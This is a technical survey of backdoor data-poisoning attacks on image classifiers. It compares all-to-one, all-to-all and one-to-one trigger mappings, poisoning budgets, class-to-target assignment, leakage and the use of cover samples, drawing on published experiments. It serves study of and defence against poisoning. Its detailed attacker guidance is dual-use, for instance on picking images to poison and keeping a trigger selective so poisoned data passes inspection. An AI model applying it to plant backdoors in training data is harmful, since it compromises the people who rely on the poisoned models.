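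An all-to-one attack is easier to learn because every poisoned sample has the label "truck", so a network that detects the trigger can predict the label perfectly. If the poisoned samples are split equally among X targets, the lowest average loss that a network can reach from the trigger alone is ln X. This is 0 for one target and 0.69 for two. For ten targets it is 2.30, the same as guessing at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. To do better, the network has to recognise what is in the image and learn which class maps to which label.

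In a one-to-one attack without cover samples, the trigger predicts the label just as well as in an all-to-one attack, so the network should learn the backdoor about as quickly. Cover samples weaken this link between trigger and label.

Rules that a classifier learns quickly also seem to be learnable from few samples. Li, Koren and colleagues report that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time when they poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 250 images. Some of the stronger attacks worked with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

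### Success rates with several targets

Wang and colleagues tested the white-square trigger described earlier with different numbers of target classes, using a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10. They assigned the target classes at random, except in the ten-target attack, which used the usual all-to-all mapping. Every class was a source class, and at a given poisoning rate each attack used the same total number of poisoned images.

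| Number of targets | Success with 5% poisoned (2,500 images) | Success with 0.2% poisoned (100 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 89.2% | below 72% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 43.8% |

At the higher rate, success falls by 8.2 points between one target and two, but by only 2.5 points between two and ten. This fits the toy model, in which a fixed vector is enough for one target but not for two.

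At the lower rate, success keeps falling as the number of targets grows. In an all-to-one attack, 100 poisoned images are all used to train the same association, whereas the ten-target attack divides the same total into about ten images for each pair of source and target. The ten-target attack's low success rate therefore reflects a shortage of samples per pair as well as a harder rule.

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap when they put ten different triggers into the same CIFAR-10 training set. They gave each trigger an equal share of the poisoned images and averaged the results over four networks.

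| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | All-to-one success | All-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% |

With ten images per trigger, an all-to-all attack averages one image per class for each trigger. Under both mappings, the same network had to learn all the triggers, so these rates may be lower than a single trigger would achieve with the same number of images.

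### How far recognition errors limit success

When an attack has several targets, the network's mistakes in recognising the source class should carry over to triggered images. An all-to-all attack could then succeed only about as often as the network classifies clean images correctly, as it did in the digit experiments in *BadNets*.

Some attacks on CIFAR-10 come close to this limit. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a success rate of 99.56% for WaNet with one target and 94% for its all-to-all version. Two other attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, also reach about 94% when all-to-all. The clean network used in the paper has an accuracy of 94.81%, so errors in recognising the source class could account for almost all of the shortfall.

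In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the clean network was 91.7% accurate, which set the limit for the ten-target attack. That attack succeeded 86.7% of the time, five points below the limit. With fewer targets the limit is higher, because the attack still succeeds when the network mistakes a cat for a dog if both have the same target. Suppose the ten classes are split into two groups of five, each with its own target, and the network's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Four in nine errors then stay within the right group, which raises the limit to 95.4%. The two-target attack succeeded 89.2% of the time. An all-to-one attack has a limit of 100%, because the network doesn't need to recognize the original class, and it succeeded 97.4% of the time.

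Moving from one target to two therefore lowers the limit by 4.6 points, while actual success fell by 8.2. Moving from one to ten lowers the limit by 8.3 points, while success fell by 10.7. Recognition errors could thus explain more than half of the loss when poisoned samples are plentiful, but much less when they are scarce. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, success fell by 44 points between one target and ten. The 8.3-point drop in the limit can explain at most about a fifth of that, so most of the loss must come from the classifier not having learned the mapping.

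A less accurate network can also fall far below its limit. Li, He and colleagues repeated their experiment on 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows their results for the BadNets trigger on two networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy in the all-to-all test | All-to-one success | All-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
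| ViT-Base | 93.7% | 97.9% | 91.6% |

The all-to-one attack worked well on both networks, but the all-to-all attack worked well only on ViT-Base, the more accurate one. On ResNet-50, the all-to-all attack succeeded far less often than the network's clean accuracy would allow. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference, because ViT-Base was pretrained on other images and ResNet-50 was trained from scratch.

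The trigger can also make the source class harder to recognize. In five-target attacks, Wang and colleagues found that small patches succeeded about 90% of the time, while patterns covering the whole image stayed below 80% at the same poisoning rate. They suggest that whole-image patterns obscure the features the network needs to identify the source class.

An attacker can avoid the limit by building information about the target into the trigger. Zhao and colleagues train a separate model to compute a faint change that pushes each image towards the features of its intended target. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this raised all-to-all success by an average of 13% over earlier methods. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) also generates a different trigger for each target, so the attacker can choose any label at test time. Because the trigger already indicates the target, the victim's network has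 less need to work out the source class. In the toy model, each target has its own vector, which can work like an all-to-one attack. These results show that several targets are easier to reach with several triggers, but the mapping is no easier to learn with a single fixed trigger.

### Choosing which classes share a target

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks with several targets do badly partly because researchers assign the targets carelessly. If cats and trucks share one target while dogs and ships share another, the network has to separate cats from dogs, which look alike. If cats and dogs share a target instead, the groups are easier to tell apart, and confusing a cat with a dog doesn't change the target.

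They take a model trained on clean data, average its features over the images of each class, and measure the distances between these averages. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby classes, and a matching algorithm gives each group a target that is as far away as possible. For two targets on CIFAR-10, one solution sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and the other seven classes to "dog". The attacker doesn't need to know what network the victim will use, since choosing the groups with a different type of network gave similar results.

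The improvements were largest on datasets with many classes, where a random assignment is unlikely to be good. The table gives the average gain over random or cyclic assignment, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Few targets | Half as many targets as classes | Every class a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 (5) | 5.8 (10) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 (50) | 5.7 (100) |
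| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 (100) | 6.4 (200) |

When there are few targets, grouping similar classes matters more than choosing distant targets. When Wang and colleagues tested 20 targets on CIFAR-100, attack success fell by 23.8 points with random groups but by only 0.8 with random targets. With 100 targets, every class is its own group, so only the choice of target can help, and choosing targets at random lowered success by 7.1 points.

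Wang and colleagues also generated 200 random two-target mappings on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks with more natural groups tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.51. Success had a correlation of 0.42 with distance to the target, which they describe as not statistically significant. The toy model gives no reason to expect distant targets to work better. If anything, an image of a cat should be easier to turn into a dog than into a truck, because its logit for "dog" is already higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the source and target classes have similar features, learning the backdoor interferes with telling them apart.

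Better assignment narrows the gap with all-to-one attacks but does not close it. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the success rate of a five-target attack from 50.7% to 73.0%, compared with 87.8% for the all-to-one attack. The five-target attack reached 87.7% only when 1% of the dataset was poisoned. That required 500 poisoned images, or about 100 per target, while the all-to-one attack needed 100 in total.

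## Comparisons with the same number of poisoned samples

When an all-to-one attack and a one-to-one attack use the same number of poisoned images, any advantage of the all-to-one attack must come from something other than having more images available to poison. The toy model above predicts little difference, provided the one-to-one attacker doesn't mind the trigger working on other classes too. In one study of image classifiers, the all-to-one attack succeeded up to 46 percentage points more often, while in others the two success rates were within five points of each other. The results probably differ largely because researchers tested the one-to-one attack on different triggered images.

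### A large advantage for all-to-one attacks

Truong and colleagues compared the two attacks by fine-tuning three networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile) on poisoned data. The number of poisoned images was always 10% of the number in the target class. That was fewer than 100 images on the flower dataset and about 300 on CIFAR-10, if the 10% refers to the training split.

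In the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, each source class supplied about 34 poisoned images. The trigger on CIFAR-10 was a faint wave of light and dark across the whole image, and on the flower photographs it was a black square 22 pixels wide.

| Dataset | Network | One-to-one success | All-to-one success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 54% ± 2 | 72% | 18 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 37% ± 2 | 71% | 34 |
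| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 13% ± 14 | 35% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 58% ± 18 | 97% | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 27% ± 7 | 73% | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 40% ± 11 | 85% | 45 |

Clean accuracy differed by at most four points between the two attacks, so the all-to-one attack's higher success did not come with more errors on ordinary images. The differences in success are also too large to be noise. Truong and colleagues give no margin of error for the all-to-one results, but their other experiments with the same attack on ResNet-50 give some idea of the variation. The attack succeeded 72%, 75% and 82% of the time in three experiments on the flower dataset, and 97% and 90% in two on CIFAR-10. Some of these figures are averages over several target classes. Variation of up to ten points could account for part of the smallest gap, but not for gaps of 34 to 46 points.

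Truong and colleagues suggest that a model learns the trigger better when it appears on images of many classes that all lead to the same target. They did not test this, but there is a plausible mechanism. If every poisoned image shows a cat, the rules "trigger means truck" and "cat with trigger means truck" fit the training data equally well. If the poisoned images show nine different classes, the model would need nine rules of the second kind, so the general rule is easier to learn. The general rule works on triggered birds as well as triggered cats, but the cat rule also works on triggered cats. This mechanism would therefore make the trigger work on more classes without necessarily making it more reliable on cats.

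### The images used to test the one-to-one attack

It therefore matters whether Truong and colleagues tested the one-to-one attack on its source class or on every class. The only test set they describe for measuring attacks contains 5% of the original data, with the trigger on every image and no images from the target class. They do not say that they used only source-class images to score the one-to-one attack. If they used the whole set, most of the test images came from classes they had never poisoned.

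Let S be the success rate on the source class. Let L be the leakage, meaning the share of triggered images from the other non-target classes that the model also assigns to the target. With K equally large classes, the score on the whole test set is

score = (S + (K − 2) × L) / (K − 1)

On CIFAR-10, the source class counts for one ninth of the score and leakage for eight ninths. An attack that worked perfectly on its source class and on nothing else would therefore score 11%, as in the earlier cat example. On the flower dataset, which has five classes, it would score 25%. A one-to-one attack could score well only by working on classes the attacker did not choose, so a precise attack would look like a failure.

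The next table assumes that the one-to-one attack was scored this way and that it worked as well on its source class as the all-to-one attack did on all its classes. The last column gives the leakage that would then produce the published score. The flower classes differ somewhat in size, so those figures are approximate.

| Dataset | Network | Assumed success on the source class | Published one-to-one score | Implied leakage |
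|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 72% | 54% | 48% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 71% | 37% | 26% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 35% | 13% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 97% | 58% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 73% | 27% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 85% | 40% | 34% |

None of these leakage rates is implausible. In the traffic-sign attack by Tang and colleagues, changing only the test images shifted the success rate of a single model by 45 points.

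The one-to-one attack could therefore have been much weaker, or just as strong on the source class but only partly spread to the others; the published scores are consistent with both. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, if the trigger worked at least as often on the source class as elsewhere, its success there was between 58% and 100%. Only NasNet-Mobile on the flower dataset has a tighter limit. Its score of 13% means the attack worked on at most about half of the source class, even with no leakage to other classes.

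### A later comparison on all classes

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* and stated the test set explicitly. In their scenario, a victim gathers training data from several sources, and an attacker controls only one of them, which may hold only some of the classes. They measure success on triggered test images from every class except the target, however few classes the attacker poisoned.

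In experiments on CIFAR-10, each attack used 1,000 poisoned images, but the number of classes these came from varied. The attack success rate fell as the number of classes decreased. The drop was much larger for a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image than for a 2-by-2-pixel patch, although the two triggers worked about equally well when the attacker could use all classes.

They also tested the attacks on satellite photographs in 21 classes, such as "harbor" and "tennis courts". They poisoned 5% of the 1,050 training images, or about 52. An average class has only 50 training images, so the single-class attack had to use roughly all the images in its class.

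| Trigger | Poisoned images from all classes | Poisoned images from one class | Minimum leakage in the single-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.6% | 69.2% | 68% |
| Blended picture | 79.8% | 32.9% | 29% |

The last column gives the lowest possible leakage, calculated from the formula above with K = 21 and complete success on the source class. The source class has a weight of only one twentieth in these scores, so they provide almost no information about how well the attack worked on that class. They do show that the model learned the patch from one class well enough to misclassify at least two thirds of the images from the others.

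Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores to what they call entanglement, in which the network learns to predict the target from the content of the poisoned images as well as the trigger. If all the poisoned images show harbors, features of harbors become part of what activates the backdoor, and a forest image with the trigger lacks those features. A blended picture resembles ordinary image content more than a patch does, which would explain why its scores drop more. By the same reasoning, a single-class attack's scores should not drop when the researcher tests it on its own source class, because the triggered test harbors have the same features as the poisoned training harbors.

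One experiment added faint noise to the poisoned images to hide their class from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With a version of CLIP adapted to satellite photographs, the success rate of the single-class patch attack rose from 69.2% to 83.7%, and the gap to the attack on all classes narrowed from 22 points to 12. For the blended trigger, the gap narrowed from 47 points to 38. With the ordinary version of CLIP and equally faint noise, the patch attack's success rate fell slightly, to 66.1%. Class content seems to be part of the reason single-class attacks are weaker, but hiding it helped reliably only when the noise was made with the adapted version of CLIP.

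In another experiment, they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 varied poisoned images from ImageNet. This attack consistently succeeded more often than one with 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images of a single class. For a trigger meant to work on any image, the variety of the poisoned images apparently mattered more than their similarity to the victim's data.

### Tests on the source classes alone

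Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) created backdoored models to test a detection method in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. Two groups of these models, each with 25 ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, allow a nearly equal comparison. The trigger was a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image that changed each affected pixel by about half a percent of the full brightness range.

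In the one-to-one group, the attacker added 1,000 triggered images of cars labeled "truck", and the attack succeeded on 97.4% of triggered cars in the test set. In the all-to-one group, the attacker added 900 triggered images, 100 from each of nine classes, and the attack succeeded on 99.0% of triggered images from those classes. The all-to-one success rate was higher by only 1.6 points, but with 100 fewer poisoned images. If the published margins of 1.4 and 0.5 points are standard deviations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

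The attacks in *L-RED*, by the same three researchers, allow a second comparison, on ResNet-18 networks. One trigger very slightly brightened a regular grid of pixels across the image, and the other changed four neighbouring pixels more strongly. As in their earlier comparison, the researchers tested each attack only on its own source classes.

| Trigger | Total poisoned images | One source class | Three source classes | Nine source classes |
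|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid over the whole image | 150 (135 with nine classes) | 92.1% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Four neighbouring pixels | 900 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 91.9% |

When the number of source classes increased from one to nine, the success rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with the grid trigger and fell by 1.2 points with the four-pixel trigger. Some of this variation may reflect the classes in each test, since the single-class attacks used only airplanes and the others also included animals. An attack on one class with 150 poisoned images succeeded more than 90% of the time.

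### Why the results differ

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. The best-supported explanation is the choice of test images. The satellite experiment tested a single-class attack on all non-target classes and found a large disadvantage. The three comparisons by Xiang and colleagues tested it on the source class and found a small disadvantage or none. The one-to-one results of Truong and colleagues resemble the satellite results, as expected if Truong and colleagues used the test set they describe. However, all the source-class results come from one research team using one dataset, and the team picked triggers and budgets that would make its attacks succeed.

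The number of poisoned images cannot be the whole explanation. Truong and colleagues used about 300 on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the 1,000 in the chessboard attack. But the grid attack in *L-RED* succeeded 92.1% of the time with only 150 poisoned images of one class, or 0.3% of the training set.

Saturation may still hide a real difference between the attacks. If every 50 poisoned images halved the failure rate of an all-to-one attack, and a one-to-one attack needed 100, the attacks would succeed 75% and 50% of the time with 100 images. With 1,000 images, both would succeed at least 99.9% of the time, even though the one-to-one attack would still need twice as many images to reach any given success rate. Success rates in the chessboard comparison were also close to 100%. The failure rates were 2.6% for one-to-one and 1.0% for all-to-one, a larger relative difference than the success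 rates suggest. The gap was wider with the grid trigger and 150 images, as expected if saturation narrows it. A test with 20 or 50 images, scored on the source class alone, would be more informative than any of these comparisons.

Differences between the triggers could also matter. The wave that Truong and colleagues put on CIFAR-10 repeats every 40 pixels, but the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the trigger is a gradual change in brightness that a network could confuse with natural lighting. The chessboard changes from one pixel to the next, which is rare in ordinary photographs. If the wave is harder to separate from the content of the image, entanglement should be stronger and the trigger should spread less to new classes. This is consistent with the gaps being larger on CIFAR-10 than on the flower dataset, where the trigger was a black square. However, CIFAR-10 also has more classes,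 which gives leakage more weight in the score.

The networks also trained for very different lengths of time. Truong and colleagues stopped training once accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which in their main experiments took about 15 epochs for ResNet-50, 17 for NasNet and 27 for NasNet-Mobile. The chessboard models trained for 200 epochs. Networks usually learn simple backdoors within the first ten epochs, so early stopping seems unlikely to have prevented the attack on its own, though it could have affected a backdoor that was harder to learn. Other training choices can change the outcome when there are few poisoned images. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and varied the training algorithm, step size and batch size. The attack's success rate ranged from 92.6% to 98.3% with SGD and from 86.3% to 91.8% with Adam.

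The choice of source and target may have helped the one-to-one chessboard attack, since cars already look like trucks. Success also depends on the target class. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 randomly chosen images, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with "airplane" as the target but only about 45% with "frog". A comparison that uses one pair of classes for the one-to-one attack can therefore make that attack look easier or harder than it usually is.

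### Whether varied images teach the trigger better

The hypothesis that a trigger should appear on many kinds of image has some support from research on choosing which images to poison. Yang and colleagues studied all-to-one attacks with very few poisoned images, where each choice matters. They wanted the chosen images to represent all the images the attacker could have used. Their measure of how badly a selection does this is

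coverage error = average over all candidate images of (distance to the nearest chosen image)²

The method measures the distance between images using features computed by a network trained on other data, so images with similar content are close together. To choose 20 images, it divides the candidates into 20 clusters and takes the image nearest the centre of each. This doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or the victim's network.

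On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, poisoning 20 randomly chosen images gave a success rate of 81.2%, while poisoning 20 images chosen for coverage gave 98.3%. Choosing for coverage also worked better than random choice with a blended trigger and on two other datasets, Tiny ImageNet and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gains ranged from 5 to 28 percentage points across the six combinations of trigger and dataset. All success rates were measured on triggered images from every class except the target.

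Random selection already takes images from many classes, so having more source classes doesn't by itself explain these gains. Further experiments with the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the class mix from that of choosing particular images.

| How the attacker chose the 20 images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% |
| At random, but with the same number from each class as the full method | 87.4% |
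| One random image from each cluster | 90.9% |
| Clustering each class separately, with the same number from each class | 96.9% |
| Full method | 98.3% |

Matching the class mix raised success by about 6 points, and choosing better images while keeping that mix added another 11. Clustering each class separately worked almost as well as clustering all the images together. The number of classes is therefore only a rough measure of variety. Two pictures of dogs can differ more than a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, and an attacker gains by choosing images that cover the differences within a class.

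Selecting images only for variety, however, worked far worse than selecting them at random. Yang and colleagues tried a method that minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image, which tends to select unusual images. The attack then succeeded only about 51% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images should represent typical candidates, with as few near-duplicates as possible.

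This supports the hypothesis of Truong and colleagues for a trigger that has to work on every class. If all the poisoned images are cats, most of the other images the trigger has to work on are far from any poisoned example. Yang and colleagues did not test a one-to-one attack, but the same principle suggests that it should do better when only the source class matters, because the attacker can use all twenty images to cover different kinds of cat. One-to-one attacks have done better in some settings where the attacker cannot both add the trigger and change the label. Examples are in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and, at all but the smallest budget, *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023).

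## Keeping the trigger from working on other classes

An attacker who poisons only images of cats may just want the classifier to label triggered cats as trucks, or may also want it to keep recognising triggered birds and ships correctly. Researchers call both attacks one-to-one, but none of the comparisons in the previous section scored attacks on whether they left other classes alone. Protecting those classes is an extra task that an all-to-one attack doesn't involve.

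Some definitions do not require the trigger to fail on other classes. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) define an attack as perfectly successful if triggered images from the source classes receive the attacker's labels and images without the trigger receive their true labels. A one-to-one attack would meet both conditions even if its trigger also worked on every other class. The definition of "source-specific" in *BadPatches* also leaves out failure on other classes. *CASSOCK* treats the trigger's leakage to other classes as a separate measure of an attack's quality, called the "false positive rate".

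### How far the trigger spreads

Xiang and colleagues measured leakage in two groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks. In both groups, all 1,000 poisoned images were cars labeled "truck". The trigger was the faint chessboard in one group and a change to four pixels in the other. For each network, they added the trigger to the test images of the eight classes that were neither source nor target and counted how many the network classified as trucks. In many networks, the trigger worked on a large share of the images in at least one of these classes. When they tried to infer the source class from the trained networks, they sometimes picked the wrong one, and the trigger worked on more than 88.4% of the images in every class they picked by mistake.

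The leakage also occurs with source and target classes other than cars and trucks. *UMD*, by Xiang and colleagues, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each with a randomly chosen source and target. For several classes outside the attack, the networks assigned more than 80% of triggered images to the target class. The paper calls this kind of leakage "almost inevitable".

However, the trigger does not always work on every class. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) mounted nine attacks across five datasets. Each attack used one source class and an ordinary object as the trigger. For instance, they pasted butterflies onto images of deer and labeled them "horse", and pasted tennis balls onto images of chihuahuas and labeled them "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. They applied an existing detection method, which looks for an unusually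 small pattern that makes the network classify images from all other classes as the target. It found such a pattern only in the butterfly and tennis ball networks. In the other seven, the trigger may still have worked on a few unpoisoned classes, which this method would have missed.

In experiments on traffic signs, Tang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and the number of classes those images came from, but did nothing to protect the remaining classes. The results suggest what determines how far the trigger's effect spreads to other classes. The table gives the share of triggered test images, from all 43 classes, that the network assigned to the target.

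| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

These figures slightly overstate leakage because they include the source and target classes. If all classes were the same size, leakage would be about 52% with 200 images from one class and 95% with 2,000 images from ten classes.

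Using ten times as many images of one class raised the share by only 12.5 points, while spreading those 2,000 images over ten classes raised it by 41.2. A many-to-one attack on ten of the 43 classes therefore comes close to an all-to-one attack unless the attacker keeps the trigger from working on the other classes. This helps an attacker who wants the trigger to work everywhere but can obtain images of only some classes. For an attacker who wants a narrow effect, each added source class makes the remaining classes harder to protect.

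### Why similar classes are affected most

Xiang and colleagues attribute the leakage in the car experiments to other classes' similarity to the source class. *UMD* attributes it to a link between trigger and target that the network learns regardless of the source class. These explanations are compatible. A general link would push every triggered image towards the target, as in the toy model, where other classes flip once the trigger is strong enough. Similarity to the source class would determine which classes flip first.

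The unit described earlier computes max(0, T + C − 1), where T is the presence of the trigger and C is the presence of a cat. C was always 0 or 1 in that example, but real networks do not separate cats from other animals so cleanly. If a dog looks enough like a cat for C to be 0.7, the unit outputs 0.7 when the dog carries the trigger, which may be enough to change the prediction. For a triggered ship with C = 0.1, the output is only 0.1. When the training data contain no triggered dogs, a high output for them adds nothing to the loss, so training has no direct way to correct it.

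Resemblance to the target could have the same effect. If images of a class already have a fairly high logit for "truck", the trigger has to add less to change the prediction. Cars and trucks look alike, so a class that resembles the source in that experiment probably resembles the target too. Xiang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their histograms of leakage rates don't test it because they don't show which class each rate belongs to.

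Even if a network had learned the intended rule perfectly, the trigger would occasionally work on other classes. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, it will also treat that dog as a cat when the trigger is present.

### How cover samples restrict the trigger

Cover samples, the correctly labeled triggered images from other classes, add a third part to the training loss:

total loss = loss on clean samples + loss on poisoned samples + sum over cover samples of loss(prediction for the triggered image, true label)

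Suppose the training set contains p poisoned cats and c cover samples. A network that responded only to the trigger would minimize its loss by giving "truck" a probability of p / (p + c) on every triggered image. This probability is 1 if there are no cover samples. If there are any, responding only to the trigger always leaves some loss, which the network can reduce by making the trigger's effect depend on the class.

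Tang and colleagues tested this with about 800 poisoned images of one kind of traffic sign (2% of the training data). Judging by their earlier results, a trigger learned from that many images of one class would work on roughly 60% of all signs. They then added different numbers of cover images.

| Cover images, as a share of the training data | Success on the source class | Errors on triggered images from other classes |
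|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 40 images) | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% (about 80) | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% (about 160) | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% (about 240) | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 1% (about 400) | 98.0% | 4.7% |

About 40 cover images were enough to eliminate most of the leakage. This effect is surprisingly large, because with 800 poisoned images and 40 cover images, about 95% of the triggered training images still had the target label. The network evidently learned from a few exceptions that the trigger applies only to the source class. Success on the source class, which was above 99% without cover images, fell by two or three percentage points.

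Adding more cover images beyond 0.6% made almost no difference. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary misclassifications rather than leakage. The network misclassified about 3.5% of clean test images, and the published rate may include triggered images that it assigned to a wrong class other than the target.

### Whether a selective attack needs more samples

Tang and colleagues conclude that their attack contaminates about as many training images as earlier attacks and could be just as easy to carry out. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' view that attacks on few classes may lack the samples they need. In the traffic-sign experiment, protecting the other classes increased the number of contaminated images by 5%, from about 800 to 840.

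However, BadNets, the earlier attack that Tang and colleagues use for comparison, used far more poisoned images than an all-to-one attack needs. Several later attacks succeeded with 50 or 100. The total also doesn't show which classes the images came from. The traffic-sign dataset has 39,209 training images, or 912 per class on average, so 800 images of one sign is nearly a whole class. An attacker limited to 20% of each class, as in the video study, would get about 182. Tang and colleagues' attack with 200 images of one class succeeded almost every time, but it used no cover images.

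A selective attack can work fairly well with a few dozen poisoned images from the source class. *CASSOCK* poisoned 5% of the source class, which is about 46 images for an average traffic sign and 250 on CIFAR-10. With the same ordinary trigger on the poisoned and cover images, the attack succeeded on 93.4% of source-class images for traffic signs and 92.8% for CIFAR-10, with leakage of 15.1% and 13.7% respectively.

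The number of cover images used is less clear. The paper sets the cover share at 5% as well. If that means 5% of every other class except the target, the attacker needed about 1,870 cover images for the traffic signs, or 40 times the number of poisoned images. Elsewhere the paper describes the two numbers as equal, which would mean about 46 cover images. That would fit the results of Tang and colleagues better, since they found similar leakage with 40.

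Cover images come from classes outside the attack, so adding more of them does not use up the limited supply of source-class images. An attacker with 19 poisoned clips of one action in UCF-101 could add one cover clip from each of 99 other actions, or about five for every poisoned clip. The attacker may not have to cover every class, though. When Tang and colleagues tested their attack against defences, they took all 400 cover images from two of the 41 available classes. They did not report how well this kept the trigger from working on the other 39.

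The number of contaminated samples therefore seems a weak objection to selective attacks on images. A shortage of source-class samples can still be a problem for a one-to-one attack, whether or not the attacker tries to prevent leakage.

### The trade-off between success and leakage

Cover samples contradict the rule that the model learns from the poisoned samples, so too many of them can weaken the backdoor on the source class as well. The sunglasses attack in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* is an example. It used 50 poisoned images of one person, from a training set with photographs of 60 people. The number of cover images, which showed other people wearing the sunglasses, ranged from 10 to 50. The table's second column gives p / (p + c), the share of triggered training images with the target label.

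| Cover images | Triggered images with the target label | Success on the source person | Leakage to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 71% | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 63% | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 50% | 75.8% | 0.6% |

Going from 10 to 50 cover images reduced leakage by only 1.1 points but lowered the attack's success rate by 21.4 points. Leakage was already low with ten images, although they could show at most ten of the 58 people to be protected. There is no test without cover images, so it is unclear how much those ten reduced leakage. The test set has only about 20 photographs per person, so the individual success rates are imprecise, but they fall steadily as cover images are added.

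Tang and colleagues saw no such decline when they increased the number of cover images tenfold. Their poisoned images always outnumbered the cover images by at least two to one, and they used 16 times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses attack did. Training on 800 examples of the source class gives a network much more evidence about when the trigger should work than training on 50. An attacker with few source-class samples therefore has to choose the number of cover images more carefully.

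*CASSOCK* also found the same trade-off between success and leakage on CIFAR-10. Increasing the share of poisoned images from 10% to 60% raised both, while increasing the share of cover images over the same range lowered both. Adding source classes also raised both, so a many-to-one attack may work more reliably on its intended classes than a one-to-one attack but is harder to confine to them. ResNet50 had slightly higher success and lower leakage than a smaller, eight-layer network, as one would expect if the selective rule depends on recognising the source class well.

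Changing the trigger can improve both measures at once. *CASSOCK* compares the ordinary trigger with three alternatives, keeping the shares of poisoned and cover images the same.

| Dataset | Success, ordinary trigger | Leakage, ordinary trigger | Success, three alternatives | Leakage, three alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 5.6% | 96.4% to 99.1% | 0.7% to 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% | 93.5% to 96.3% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
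| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 15.1% | 94.6% to 96.2% | 1.9% to 3.5% |

Leakage fell in all nine comparisons, and success rose in eight. So making a trigger selective does not have to cause losses as large as those in the sunglasses attack. However, two of the alternatives also change the training loss function, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

The difference was largest in face recognition, again with sunglasses as the trigger. With leakage at 0%, the ordinary attack succeeded on only 48.7% of images of the source person, compared with 86.1% for one of the alternatives. *CASSOCK* suggests that the network had difficulty learning opposite responses to the same sunglasses on different faces. A shortage of photographs may also have contributed, since the dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, just over two per person.

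### When an attacker needs selectivity

The only thing an all-to-one attacker needs to know about the victim's classes is the target label. To make cover samples, an attacker also needs examples of other classes and the victim's labels for them. Someone who supplies only the harbor photographs for a satellite dataset can poison those, but has no images of forests or tennis courts to use as cover samples. This attacker can make the trigger work on harbors but has little control over what it does on other classes.

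The trigger affects how easily cover samples pass inspection. Correctly labeled photographs of various people in sunglasses look normal, but other objects suit only some classes. Xiang et al.'s *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* gives the example of a bird in the sky, which looks natural in outdoor scenes but not in underwater ones. It makes sense for an attacker with such a trigger to poison only the classes where the bird fits, because adding it to underwater photographs as cover samples would reintroduce the odd images the attacker was trying to avoid.

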